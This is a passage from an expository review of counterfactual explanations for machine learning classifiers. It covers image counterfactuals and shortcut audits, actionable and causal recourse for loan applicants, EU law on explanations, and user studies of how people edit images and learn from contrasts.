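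| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, joint energy models | Implausibility, joint energy models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful of the three and the least plausible. REVISE returned realistic houses even though the classifier had apparently not learned what realistic houses look like. For the joint energy models, REVISE's counterfactuals were as faithful as ECCCo's, and both were plausible. A generative model therefore seems to distort the explanation least when the classifier has learned the data well, but a person who needs an explanation usually doesn't know whether the classifier has done so.

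The measure favours ECCCo, which lowers the same energy that produces the generated examples. The evidence from images is also weak. For an ordinary network on handwritten digits, all the methods scored between 0.243 and 0.248 on unfaithfulness, while ECCCo's implausibility was clearly the worst, at 0.420 against 0.344 for the plain search. The measure needs the classifier's gradients, meaning how its scores respond to tiny changes in the input, so it can't assess decision trees, whose answers change in jumps.

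In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) argue that the plausibility of an explanation should come from the classifier, not from the method that generates it.

### Who steers a diffusion model?

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to get realistic images without letting the generator decide what a class looks like. Their method, DVCE, uses a diffusion model that learned from photographs without class labels, so information about the target class has to come from elsewhere. As the model removes noise from the image, DVCE shifts each step in this direction:

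0.1 × g_class − 0.15 × g_distance

The first direction, g_class, raises the classifier's confidence in the target class fastest. The second, g_distance, moves the image away from the original fastest, so subtracting it keeps the image close to the original. DVCE scales both directions to the same length, which lets the same weights work for different images and classifiers.

This steers well if the classifier is robust to adversarial changes. With an ordinary classifier, g_class mostly adds patterns like the faint grain on the handwritten 3. After a barely visible change to a photograph of a ladybird, one such classifier was 99% confident that it showed a weevil.

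DVCE therefore adds a robust helper classifier. It uses the helper's direction if that is within 30° of the explained classifier's direction, and otherwise a direction between the two, exactly 30° from the explained classifier's. Each small step should still raise the explained classifier's confidence. But unrelated directions in an image with thousands of pixels are almost at right angles. If the two classifiers' directions are unrelated, the compromise combines 0.87 of the explained classifier's direction (the cosine of 30°) with 0.5 of the helper's (the sine). The helper could supply most of what a person sees, despite its smaller share. In tests by Augustin and colleagues, limits of 30° or more always produced visible features of the target class, but limits of 15° or less often produced none.

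Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the helper's contribution by running the method with and without it. They also checked how often other trained classifiers assigned the results to the target class. One of the networks they tried to explain was untrained, with random weights.

| Network explained | It gave the target class, with helper | It gave the target class, without | Others saw the target class, with helper | Others saw the target class, without |
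|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 30–64% | 1–28% |

The untrained network never put its counterfactual images in the target class, but other classifiers put up to 23% of them there. Without the helper, that share fell almost to zero, so the target class must have come from the helper. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that doesn't change the explained classifier's prediction, which would remove all of the untrained network's images.

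It wouldn't solve the problem for AlexNet. AlexNet's answer changed just as often without the helper, although other classifiers rarely recognised the target class in the images made that way. AlexNet does classify the helper's more realistic images as members of the class, but the features a person notices in them may have little to do with why its answer changed.

### Shortcuts that realistic images have exposed

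Even so, realistic counterfactuals have revealed features that nobody wanted a classifier to use. When Augustin and colleagues changed photographs so that a classifier would label them "white shark", cages appeared. When the target was "tench", a fish, human hands and faces appeared. Many of the training photographs for these classes show divers' cages or anglers holding their catch. The diffusion model was trained on the same collection, so it could have added these details itself. The "bee" result is stronger evidence about the classifier, because the images gained flowers but no bee. A generator completing a typical scene would presumably have drawn the insect too, so flowers were apparently enough for the classifier to predict "bee".

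*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a counterfactual from "not smiling" to "smiling" that leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark more opaque. The study calls this a false counterfactual because the smile hasn't changed. It may still be a faithful explanation of the classifier, and it suggests that the classifier learned to use the watermark.

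*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, describes a much larger audit, covering five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps. The researchers used ordinary photographs and images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They trained a separate generative model for each classifier and each type of image.

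For each original image, the generative model produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. The researchers compared these two versions with each other, which guards against changes that the generator makes to every image. They also trained the generators to change an attribute only if doing so moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. With the snow classifier, that should leave the animal's legs and eyes unchanged.

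Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which. They said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

| Difference between the images | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | more malignant, with one exception | dermatologists use it too |
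| Pinker surrounding skin | more benign for some, more malignant for others | probably lighting or colour balance |
| More hair | usually more benign in dermatoscope images | may hint at the place on the body |
| More skin grooves | more benign for two classifiers | may hint at place, age or sun exposure |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier except ModelDerm, which treated darker lesions as more benign in dermatoscope images, a type of image it was not trained on. DeGrave and colleagues found no medical literature establishing that dermatologists commonly use the listed features of the surrounding skin. In one case, the app Scanoma misclassified a harmless mark as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

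The researchers then tested the finding about pink skin without a generative model. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images with a formula and recorded how the classifiers' outputs changed. As in the counterfactuals, the classifier DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant. This is strong evidence that the effect came from the classifiers. The researchers had no equally reliable way to add or remove most of the other features, so the evidence for those depends more on the generators.

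In the audit, malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, but the generators may mix up skin tone with lighting, so it's unclear from the images which of the two the classifiers responded to. The dermatologists could only report differences they noticed and could describe. They had removed images with visible artefacts beforehand, which may have hidden some patterns that matter to a classifier but look unnatural to a person.

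In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) use classifiers of tumour tissue that rely on the same features as the diffusion model. A change in those features that alters the classifier's prediction therefore also guides the image the diffusion model generates. The researchers separated differences in the tissue from differences in staining, which depend on how a laboratory prepares a slide. The tissue accounted for most of the change in predictions of a genetic marker in bowel cancer. But this approach needs a classifier built on the shared features, so it couldn't be used directly on a finished app like Scanoma.

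### Tests with a planted shortcut

In a real audit, nobody has a complete list of the features a classifier uses, so nobody notices when the counterfactuals miss a shortcut. In some recent tests, researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the counterfactuals reveal it.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) tests a method that uses counterfactuals to rank visual features, without information about where the shortcut is. In one artificial dataset, the correct answer depended on one number, and a second number was planted to correlate with it. The method ranked these two highest among about 1,000 features and scored all the others zero. In photographs of fireboats, the planted shortcut was a jet of water, and the method ranked it first.

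Correcting the classifier for the features that the researchers marked as spurious raised its accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. Most of the classifier's avoidable mistakes had therefore been on images without this shortcut, which supports the ranking.

The same method found a shortcut that nobody had planted. For "freight car", one of the highest-ranked features was a view along railway tracks, and the counterfactuals often contained no freight car. When the object is missing, as the bee was from the flowers, a reader can't easily mistake it for what the classifier is responding to.

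*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) proposes a score for such tests. It measures how often one of two competing features dominates the classifier's decision, then how often the counterfactuals change that feature. The two rates should match if the method is faithful. The paper also checks whether each counterfactual works on a copy of the classifier, trained from a different random start to imitate the original. A counterfactual that fails on the copy may depend on a quirk of the original network, but that quirk is still part of the classifier people are using.

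Other tests start with a suspected shortcut. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, at ten levels of correlation between the diagnosis and the X-ray view. Changing the view with a generative model revealed that classifiers relied on the view, which accuracy figures had not shown. The researchers also used counterfactuals to retrain classifiers, then checked them with a different generator because a classifier might seem robust when it had only learned to fit one generator's edits.

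For text, *UNMASK* (2026) checks real examples before generating any counterfactuals. It selects texts that contain a suspicious feature but whose correct label contradicts the one the feature suggests. If the classifier gives the suggested label significantly more often for these than for texts without the feature, *UNMASK* then tests the feature with counterfactuals. The first step doesn't depend on a generator to produce realistic text.

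For images, *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) confines the change to a region chosen in advance. In the photograph of the husky, a generator could then draw snow without touching the dog. If the answer changed to "wolf", the reader would know that changing the background was enough. A search confined to the dog would fail, but this failure would be weaker evidence, because the generator might be unable to draw a change that would alter the answer.

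## What makes a counterfactual something a person can act on?

A counterfactual can be plausible and faithful and still be no use to the person who receives it. If the invented bank's classifier favours younger applicants, a younger version of a refused applicant may resemble many real customers, but no one can become younger. Neither a density estimate nor a generative model would rule out this counterfactual, because records of existing people don't show which changes a person can make.

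*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a harder case, the credit score. An otherwise similar applicant with a better score may well exist, and scores do change, but people can't change theirs directly. They have to change something that affects it, such as their salary or savings. A refused applicant needs recourse, a set of actions that would turn the refusal into an approval.

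### Searching only the changes a person could make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build these limits into the search. Their method works for classifiers that add up weighted features, as the invented bank's does. For a refused person x, it looks for an action a, meaning a list of changes to the features, that solves this problem:

minimise cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

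Here +1 is the favourable decision and A(x) is the set of actions open to that person. A fixed feature, such as age, cannot change. A one-way feature, such as having a doctorate, can go from "no" to "yes" but not back. Counts must stay whole numbers, so the recommended changes never include a fractional number of credit cards.

Each changeable feature has a list of permitted changes, and each change has a variable that is 1 if the person makes it and 0 otherwise. This turns the search into an integer program, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it exactly, and took under a tenth of a second in Ustun and colleagues' experiments.

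Suppose the bank's applicant, with an income of 60 and savings of 10, could raise income by 0, 10 or 20 and savings by 0, 5 or 10. Six of the nine combinations add the missing 20 points. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring how many percentiles each feature moves within the population and comparing combinations by their largest move. Raising income by 20 might move the applicant from the 50th percentile to the 75th, a move of 25, and raising savings by 10 might move them from the 40th to the 80th, a move of 40. If raising income by 10 and savings by 5 moves them by 14 and 22 percentiles, the largest move is only 22, so the solver picks that combination.

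For advice to individuals, the proposed cost function adds up the cost of changing each feature, and that cost rises steeply near the top of the feature's distribution. Moving from the 90th percentile of income to the 95th has about 6.6 times the cost of moving from the 50th to the 55th. After finding the lowest-cost action, the method rules out changing that same combination of features and solves the problem again, repeating this to give the person a list of alternatives.

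The solver can also prove that no permitted action works. If the applicant can't earn more and can save at most 5 more, the best possible score is 90, so the bank offers this person no recourse. An ordinary search that finds nothing doesn't prove this, because it may have missed an action that works.

Ustun and colleagues used the method to audit classifiers trained on records of 30,000 credit card customers. Discouraging the use of many features more strongly during training had little effect on accuracy, but it raised the median difficulty score for recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse. They traced the lack of recourse to one fixed feature, whether the customer had ever defaulted on a loan. A lender could replace it with whether the customer had defaulted recently.

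A second audit used training data without people under 35, to imitate the shortage of young adults in real credit records. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 when the training data included them.

The results depend heavily on which features the researchers allow to change. In the second audit, they treated every feature except age and number of dependants as actionable. The changes proposed to one 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, which the person could do but no sensible lender would recommend.

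### From changed features to actions

Ustun and colleagues treat each feature as if it could change alone. Karimi and colleagues object that the differences between two records can't simply be read as a list of actions, because changing one feature often changes others.

If savings stay the same, the bank's applicant needs 20 more in income. But if each extra unit of income also adds 0.3 to savings, it raises the score by 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 points, so the applicant needs only 20 / 1.6 = 12.5 more.

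Karimi and colleagues calculate such effects with a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each feature in terms of its causes and a remainder specific to the person. Here, savings = 0.3 × income + u, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the remainder from the applicant's record: u = 10 − 0.3 × 60 = −8. This applicant has saved 8 less than the income alone would predict.
2. Carry out the action by setting income to 72.5.
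3. Work out what follows: savings become 0.3 × 72.5 − 8 = 13.75, and the score is 72.5 + 27.5 = 100.

A causal intervention sets one feature and lets the consequences follow. Karimi and colleagues look for the interventions that take the least effort, regardless of how far the person ends up from the starting point. In their example, the balance again rises by 0.3 of any increase in salary, and the person has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. Raising the salary by $10,000 moves this person further than raising the balance by $5,000, but takes about half as much effort by their measure, because the balance then rises by $3,000 without a separate intervention.

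The consequences of a change can also work against the person. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers whose classifier recommends a higher rice field, but air gets colder with altitude, so the move may not improve the prediction. The bank's applicant would have a similar problem if the better-paid job were in an expensive city, where each extra unit of income reduced savings by 0.2. An income of 80 would then leave savings of 6 and a score of 92, so the bank would refuse again.

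The form of the intervention matters too. If a relative gives the applicant 5, the gift adds to whatever the applicant saves out of income, which Karimi and colleagues call an additive intervention. A structural intervention would instead fix savings at 15, so that extra income no longer affected savings.

| Assumption | Extra income needed | Final income | Final savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings don't respond to income | 20 | 80 | 10 |
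| Each unit of income adds 0.3 to savings | 12.5 | 72.5 | 13.75 |
| The same, with a gift of 5 | 6.25 | 66.25 | 16.9 |
| Savings fixed at 15 | 10 | 70 | 15 |
| Each unit of income takes 0.2 from savings | 33.3 | 93.3 | 3.3 |

Karimi and colleagues also tried the approach on German credit records. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the older method. Under the causal method, he would have had to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also have shortened the repayment period. For 50 people refused credit, the older recommendations required on average 39% more effort with one kind of classifier and 65% more with another.

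Karimi and colleagues prove that the causal method's recommendations never take more effort than the older ones if the causal model is right. In this experiment, they fitted the model to the data with straight lines and then used it to judge both methods, so the causal method was bound to do at least as well. The percentages therefore show how much effort could be saved if someone had the causal knowledge.

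Wachter and colleagues avoided this difficulty, because one can say what a classifier would have output without knowing anything about causes. But readers may draw causal conclusions anyway. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments and found that counterfactual explanations unjustifiably changed people's beliefs about what causes what in the world.

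### Getting accepted without getting better

The applicant wants the bank's approval, while the bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) uses "acceptance" for a favourable change in the classifier's decision and "improvement" for a favourable change in the outcome the classifier predicts.

In their example, a hospital uses a classifier to screen visitors for Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and might then be let in, but they would be just as infectious. Vaccination would lower the actual risk. Taking the cough drops is gaming, because it changes the prediction without improving the outcome. Freiesleben's loan applicant who claims two more pets than they have is gaming the bank in the same way. Buying two pets would be honest, but it would still be gaming if pets have no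 effect on repayment.

Karimi and colleagues' approach doesn't prevent this, because their causal model links the features to one another but leaves out the outcome. One of their examples of an action is borrowing from family to raise a bank balance. A loan of 10 from a relative would get the invented bank's applicant approved but leave them with another debt.

König and colleagues add the outcome to the causal model. For each action a, they estimate the probability of improvement:

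γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x)

Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying the loan, and do(a) means that a person with features x carries out action a. Among the actions for which γ reaches a chosen level, the method recommends the one that requires the least effort. It never recommends cough drops, because only acting on the causes of infection can change γ.

Improvement then leads to acceptance if the classifier's scores reflect the improvement. If the average score after the action equals γ, the probability of improvement, and the classifier accepts scores above a threshold t, the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − t) / (1 − t). With a threshold of 0.5, a 95% chance of improvement gives at least a 90% chance of acceptance, while a 75% chance gives at least 50%.

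König and colleagues compared their method with ordinary counterfactuals and with the causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues on four artificial or partly artificial datasets. In one, an employer's classifier predicted programming skill from causes such as a degree and from signs such as activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The two older methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as recording more code changes, while the new method recommended getting a degree or more experience. On the three datasets that allowed gaming, the older methods' improvement rates were close to zero.

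König and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the same data. These were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older methods' advice, but almost as likely as the original classifier to accept people who had improved. However, improving takes more effort than gaming the classifier, and the experiments assumed correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available.

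A lender could instead make its classifier rely less on features that are easy to game, but this could make the classifier less accurate, since such features often predict well. For example, a cough is a good sign of infection, even though suppressing it doesn't cure the infection.

König and colleagues therefore separate advice from grounds for contesting a decision. Someone refused partly because of how many pets they have should be told this so that they can object, but shouldn't be advised to buy more pets. An explanation for contesting a decision has to be faithful to the classifier, while advice has to fit the causes of the outcome and may leave out features the classifier uses. König and colleagues add that gaming may be justified when a classifier's task is morally questionable.

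### Four assumptions behind the advice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four unstated assumptions that such advice usually makes.

One condition is that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action. Somebody told to increase their income could change jobs, ask for a raise or work more hours. If the lender also counts time in the current job, changing jobs raises one feature and resets the other, so the applicant may be rejected despite reaching the stated income. Waiting for a raise increases both, so a smaller raise may be enough. A causal model could represent these differences, but Karimi and colleagues left for later work the case where a single action changes several features at once. Ustun and colleagues suggest telling people which other features must not change, or recommending a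 slightly larger change than the minimum as a buffer.

Another assumption is that the training data can put features on a common scale. In one lender's records, a year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in a competitor's to $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice, and neither figure measures effort. The same objection applies to scaling features by their typical spread, as Wachter and colleagues do, and to using percentiles. Ustun and colleagues reply that an expert can specify how hard each feature is to change, but Barocas and colleagues point out that the difficulty also differs from person to person.

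Choosing the easiest change can also hide that a decision depended largely on something fixed, such as race. Credit law in the United States requires lenders to give "principal reasons" for a refusal, and in practice they give no more than four. One officially suggested way to choose these reasons is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, which may be the hardest to change.

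The advice also assumes that following it won't affect the rest of the person's life. Someone planning to move to a job with better health insurance would be foolish to stay in their current one just to lengthen their employment record. A higher income, on the other hand, has benefits beyond the loan, so it may be worth more effort than the lender calculates. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, also see a weakness in counterfactual advice when the algorithm doesn't know a person's circumstances.

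To protect applicants' autonomy, a lender could collect more information about their health, families and plans, but that would invade their privacy. It could instead offer a diverse set of counterfactuals, or an interactive tool such as the one in *GAM Coach* (2023), and let applicants use what they know about themselves. Barocas and colleagues warn that this could eventually reveal the classifier. An applicant to the invented bank who learns that either (80, 10) or (60, 20) would just pass can work out from these two answers that savings count twice as much as income and that the pass mark is equivalent to an income of 100 with no savings. Working out a classifier with hundreds of features would take many more answers, and Ustun and colleagues propose calculating a minimum number so that lenders can judge the risk.

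The last assumption is that the classifier will stay the same. Lenders regularly retrain theirs, so the advice may be out of date before the applicant has followed it. Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must keep. König and colleagues reply that if following the advice only games the classifier, keeping the promise commits the lender to a wrong decision. Advice that leads to real improvement needs less protection, because any accurate classifier should detect the improvement.

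Even an unchanged classifier can mislead people if its scores don't always rise as a feature increases. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours two to four years in a job but not five or more, so an applicant who stays too long does worse. The outcome may also involve more than a yes or no. A lender could explain how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that a cheaper loan was possible.

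### Adding domain rules and personal preferences

People affected by a decision seem to care whether they can act on the explanation. In a workshop paper, Kirfel and Liefgreen (2021) report that actionability shapes how people perceive counterfactual explanations. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, propose that actionability is one of the primary needs of people affected by such decisions.

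Some recent methods let people supply knowledge that the data lack. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* presents DANCE, which links features in a network. A link can be a linear relationship, like the 0.3 between income and savings, or a conditional probability, such as a zero probability that a man is pregnant. An expert can specify the links, or the method can learn them from data. DANCE penalizes counterfactuals that break these links, in addition to the usual penalties for missing the target class, making large changes, changing many features and returning similar answers. With the 0.3 link, raising income to 80 while leaving savings at 10 would incur a penalty, because savings should have risen to 16.

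The researchers developed DANCE with an email marketing company, whose classifier predicts which campaigns recipients will ignore. DANCE's counterfactuals can suggest a shorter subject line or a different sending time, both of which a marketer can control. But DANCE treats links between features as plausibility constraints, not causal claims. A link learned from data can keep income and savings in realistic proportion, but it doesn't show that earning more would make an applicant save more.

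*P2CE* (Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) allows for differences in preference by measuring change in three ways: the average change in the numerical features, in standard deviations; the largest change in any one of them; and the number of features changed. An answer is Pareto-optimal if no other answer is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. P2CE also rejects answers that an outlier detector considers unlike the data.

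Suppose that the standard deviation is 20 for income and 5 for savings, and that the search again moves income in steps of 10 and savings in steps of 5. For the bank's applicant, three answers are Pareto-optimal:

| Change | Average change | Largest change | Features changed | Within the usual band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +20 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | yes |
| Savings +10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | no |
| Income +10, savings +5 | 0.75 | 10 | 2 | yes |

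If the outlier detector rejects everything outside the usual band, the applicant can choose between a large rise in income and smaller rises in both. P2CE can also hold fixed any features the user says can't change. It works with any classifier, whereas Ustun and colleagues' integer program needs one that computes a weighted sum. But P2CE can't give the kind of proof that their program does, because it abandons parts of the search when it estimates that the remaining features can't raise the score enough.

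Neither method accounts for how hard it would be for this applicant to earn 10 more. The plausibility filter could even remove the only option for an applicant who can't get a raise.

### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the full judgment in the case of the €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions. This contradicts Wachter and colleagues' 2017 reading of the GDPR, but the judgment allows the national court to find the kind of explanation they proposed "sufficiently transparent and intelligible".

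That wording permits counterfactual information but does not require it. The duty is to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither the algorithm alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard.

The judgment doesn't require the explanation to be actionable either. The explanation's main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A court-appointed expert had said that the credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, should disclose certain kinds of data if it had used them, including date of birth, address and sex. A statement that the customer would have passed if she had been a man might therefore be adequate. She couldn't act on it, but it would give her a strong reason to object.

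The explanation must describe the real assessment. The company had given the customer information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had refused her on the basis of the company's assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if the national court finds that this information didn't match the actual profiling, the company must explain how it reached the actual result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must still give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

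## What changes do people make, and which explanations help them?

Designers of counterfactual methods have mostly relied on intuition about what people find plausible or useful. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which 31% of papers on counterfactual explanations tested them on people, and only about 7% used people to compare methods. These tests usually give people a finished explanation to judge or use. Delaney and colleagues had people make the changes themselves, then ran four methods on the same images.

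### How people corrected a classifier

The researchers trained one classifier on handwritten digits and another on quick drawings of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. Both were right at least 97% of the time. The researchers then randomly picked 50 digits and 30 drawings that the classifiers had got wrong. Forty-two people edited the digits, and five people edited the drawings in a pilot study.

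Each person saw one image at a time, with the classifier's wrong answer and the right one. For example, the image might be a 5 that the classifier had labelled a 3. People were told to change the image "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5", using a pen, an eraser and a button for starting again. Half of the people editing digits were told to make the smallest possible changes.

People changed the digits significantly more than the plain search, CEM and the prototype method did. REVISE, which searches inside a generative model, made larger changes than people did in Manhattan distance and similar ones in straight-line distance. People who were told to make the smallest possible changes edited less than the others, but still more than the methods that aim for small changes.

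People also made a different kind of change. When the classifier mistook the helicopter for a mushroom, they added rotor blades, which none of the four methods did. When it mistook an unfinished pizza for a mushroom, they drew in the missing parts.

Delaney and colleagues measured the classifier's confidence in the changed images by running it repeatedly with a random selection of its internal units switched off and averaging the probability it gave to the correct class. They also tested how well the changed images represented that class by giving them to a simple program as its only examples. The program assigned each test image the class of the nearest example. The score is the program's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy with well-chosen typical examples.

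| Who or what made the changes | Confidence, digits | Confidence, drawings | Score as examples, digits | Score as examples, drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.62 | 0.34 | 43% | 41% |
| CEM | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43% | 41% |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49% | 46% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% | 49% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50% | 56% |

The gap in confidence is large, but it partly reflects different goals. A search for the smallest change stops soon after the classifier's answer changes, so its results should lie close to the decision boundary. The low figures for the drawings are more of a problem, because with five classes the most probable class must have a probability of at least 0.2. CEM's average of 0.19 therefore means some of its changes no longer worked when parts of the network were turned off. People's digits were barely better examples of their class than the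 prototype method's.

Delaney and colleagues also compared the changed images with prototypes, real images chosen to represent each class. They counted two images as similar if training the classifier on either one would adjust its weights in the same direction. By this measure, the images people made were closer to the prototypes than the images made by any of the four methods, for both digits and drawings. The researchers conclude that people make larger, meaningful changes and are guided by what a typical member of the target class looks like.

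### Did the task call for a small change?

The people in this study could already see that the digit was a 5, so their edits don't show how much an image has to change before a person sees a different digit. Their task was to turn a poor 5 into a better one, and the obvious way to do that is to make it more typical. A more direct test would give people a clear 3 and ask for the smallest change that would make other people read it as a 9.

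People also had less information than the methods. A search algorithm checks the classifier at every step and can stop as soon as the output changes. In the procedure that Delaney and colleagues describe, people edited each image without this feedback. Someone who doesn't know where the boundary is has good reason to go well past it, even when told to change as little as possible. A pen and an eraser are also poor tools for changing hundreds of pixels by a barely visible amount, so people could hardly make the change that was smallest in the classifier's terms.

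Participants were asked to help the program, which is slightly different from explaining its mistake. Someone explaining why a 5 looked like a 3 might point to one misleading gap in a stroke, whereas someone helping the program might redraw the whole digit to be safe. The participants were all computer science students, who may have had ideas about what a classifier needs. They never chose between human and machine edits, so the study shows what people produce under these instructions, not which explanations they prefer.

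For each image, the researchers averaged everybody's edits into one picture before comparing it with the methods' results. Averaging different edits makes the measured change smaller, so it can't explain why people's changes were larger. Suppose half of the people add a stroke of 40 white pixels in one place and half add the same stroke somewhere else. Each person's edit is a straight-line distance of about 6.3 from the original image, but the average picture, which has two grey strokes, is only 4.5 away. Averaging could still make the result look more typical than most individual edits, because it fades out personal quirks.

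Despite these problems, one result still shows that the classifier responds to the strokes people consider important. People who knew nothing about its weights added ordinary pen strokes, and its average confidence in the right digit rose to 0.94. A search for the smallest change leaves these strokes out because other, smaller changes reach the boundary.

### What people change when they imagine an alternative

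Psychologists have long studied the alternatives people imagine to real events. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that some counterfactuals are more helpful than others, and that the ones people create for themselves are a guide to which ones to give them. She observes that people tend to imagine adding something to a situation instead of taking something away. Delaney and colleagues saw the same tendency in their study, where people drew new marks more often than they erased old ones.

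Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, also note that when people mentally undo an event, they tend to change something recent, exceptional or that a person could have controlled. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, add that people imagining how an accident could have been avoided don't spontaneously change continuous quantities such as time or speed. Many counterfactual methods do change such quantities. The invented bank's answer of 4 more in income and 8 more in savings is the nearest by straight-line distance, but few refused applicants would think of it themselves.

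Researchers disagree about whether people find an imagined alternative more plausible when it is closer to what happened. Kuhl and colleagues cite experiments in which perceived plausibility rose with perceived similarity. Delaney and colleagues reply that psychologists have not commonly equated the two, and that plausibility more often depends on how well something fits what a person already knows. These accounts can lead to different judgments about the same image. A 5 with two stray pixels is very similar to the original, but a neatly redrawn 5 better fits what people know about fives.

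Counterfactuals also take effort. Warren and colleagues report that people who imagine a bad event spontaneously come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones. In eye-tracking experiments, people who heard a causal statement looked at one picture, while people who heard a counterfactual looked at several, apparently because they were considering both what happened and what might have happened. Considering both could make a counterfactual more informative or harder to follow.

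### A classifier as the teacher

If a counterfactual is a near miss in reverse, it should also be useful for teaching. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried this with photographs of birds. Their method takes photographs of two species and copies into the first photograph the region of the second bird that most increases the classifier's score for the second species. It repeats this until the classifier's answer changes, which took 5.3 copies on average for species that look alike.

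Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning then learned to tell pairs of bird species apart. Each session had nine training photographs and five test photographs, with the species called "Alpha" and "Bravo". When a student made a mistake in training, one version of the lesson highlighted the regions that the counterfactual method had found in the two birds. Another highlighted the region that mattered most to the classifier's answer, without contrasting the two species. In a third, students learned only that their answer was wrong.

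| Feedback after a mistake | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual regions in both birds | 78.8% |
| Most important region, no contrast | 74.3% |
| "Wrong" only | 71.1% |

The results are in the hoped-for order, but the evidence is weak. The advantage of counterfactual regions over "wrong" alone reached a confidence level of 87%, below the 95% researchers usually require. Their advantage over highlighting without a contrast reached 51%, so it could easily be due to chance. Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning also did better with the counterfactual regions (72.4% against 61.7%), but that is a very small sample.

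*SCOUT* (2020) describes this feedback as much more effective than telling learners whether they were right, a stronger claim than those results can support. But it also improves the experiment by darkening the training photographs everywhere except in the highlighted regions, so learners can't pick up the difference from some other part of the bird.

A contrast may also fail to teach if it compares the wrong things. When Goyal and colleagues analysed their method's results on the bird photographs, the regions it picked out in the two birds showed the same part of the body only about 20% of the time. The lessons paired birds in similar poses, which may have raised that share. In one case, replacing a bird's head with another bird's long legs raised the classifier's score, but a learner can't conclude much from comparing a head with legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) reports a larger teaching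 experiment with 155 pairs of classes, in which people learned better when the matched regions showed corresponding parts. Winston's program also had to match corresponding parts, the pillars and top of one arrangement with those of the other, before it could find the difference.

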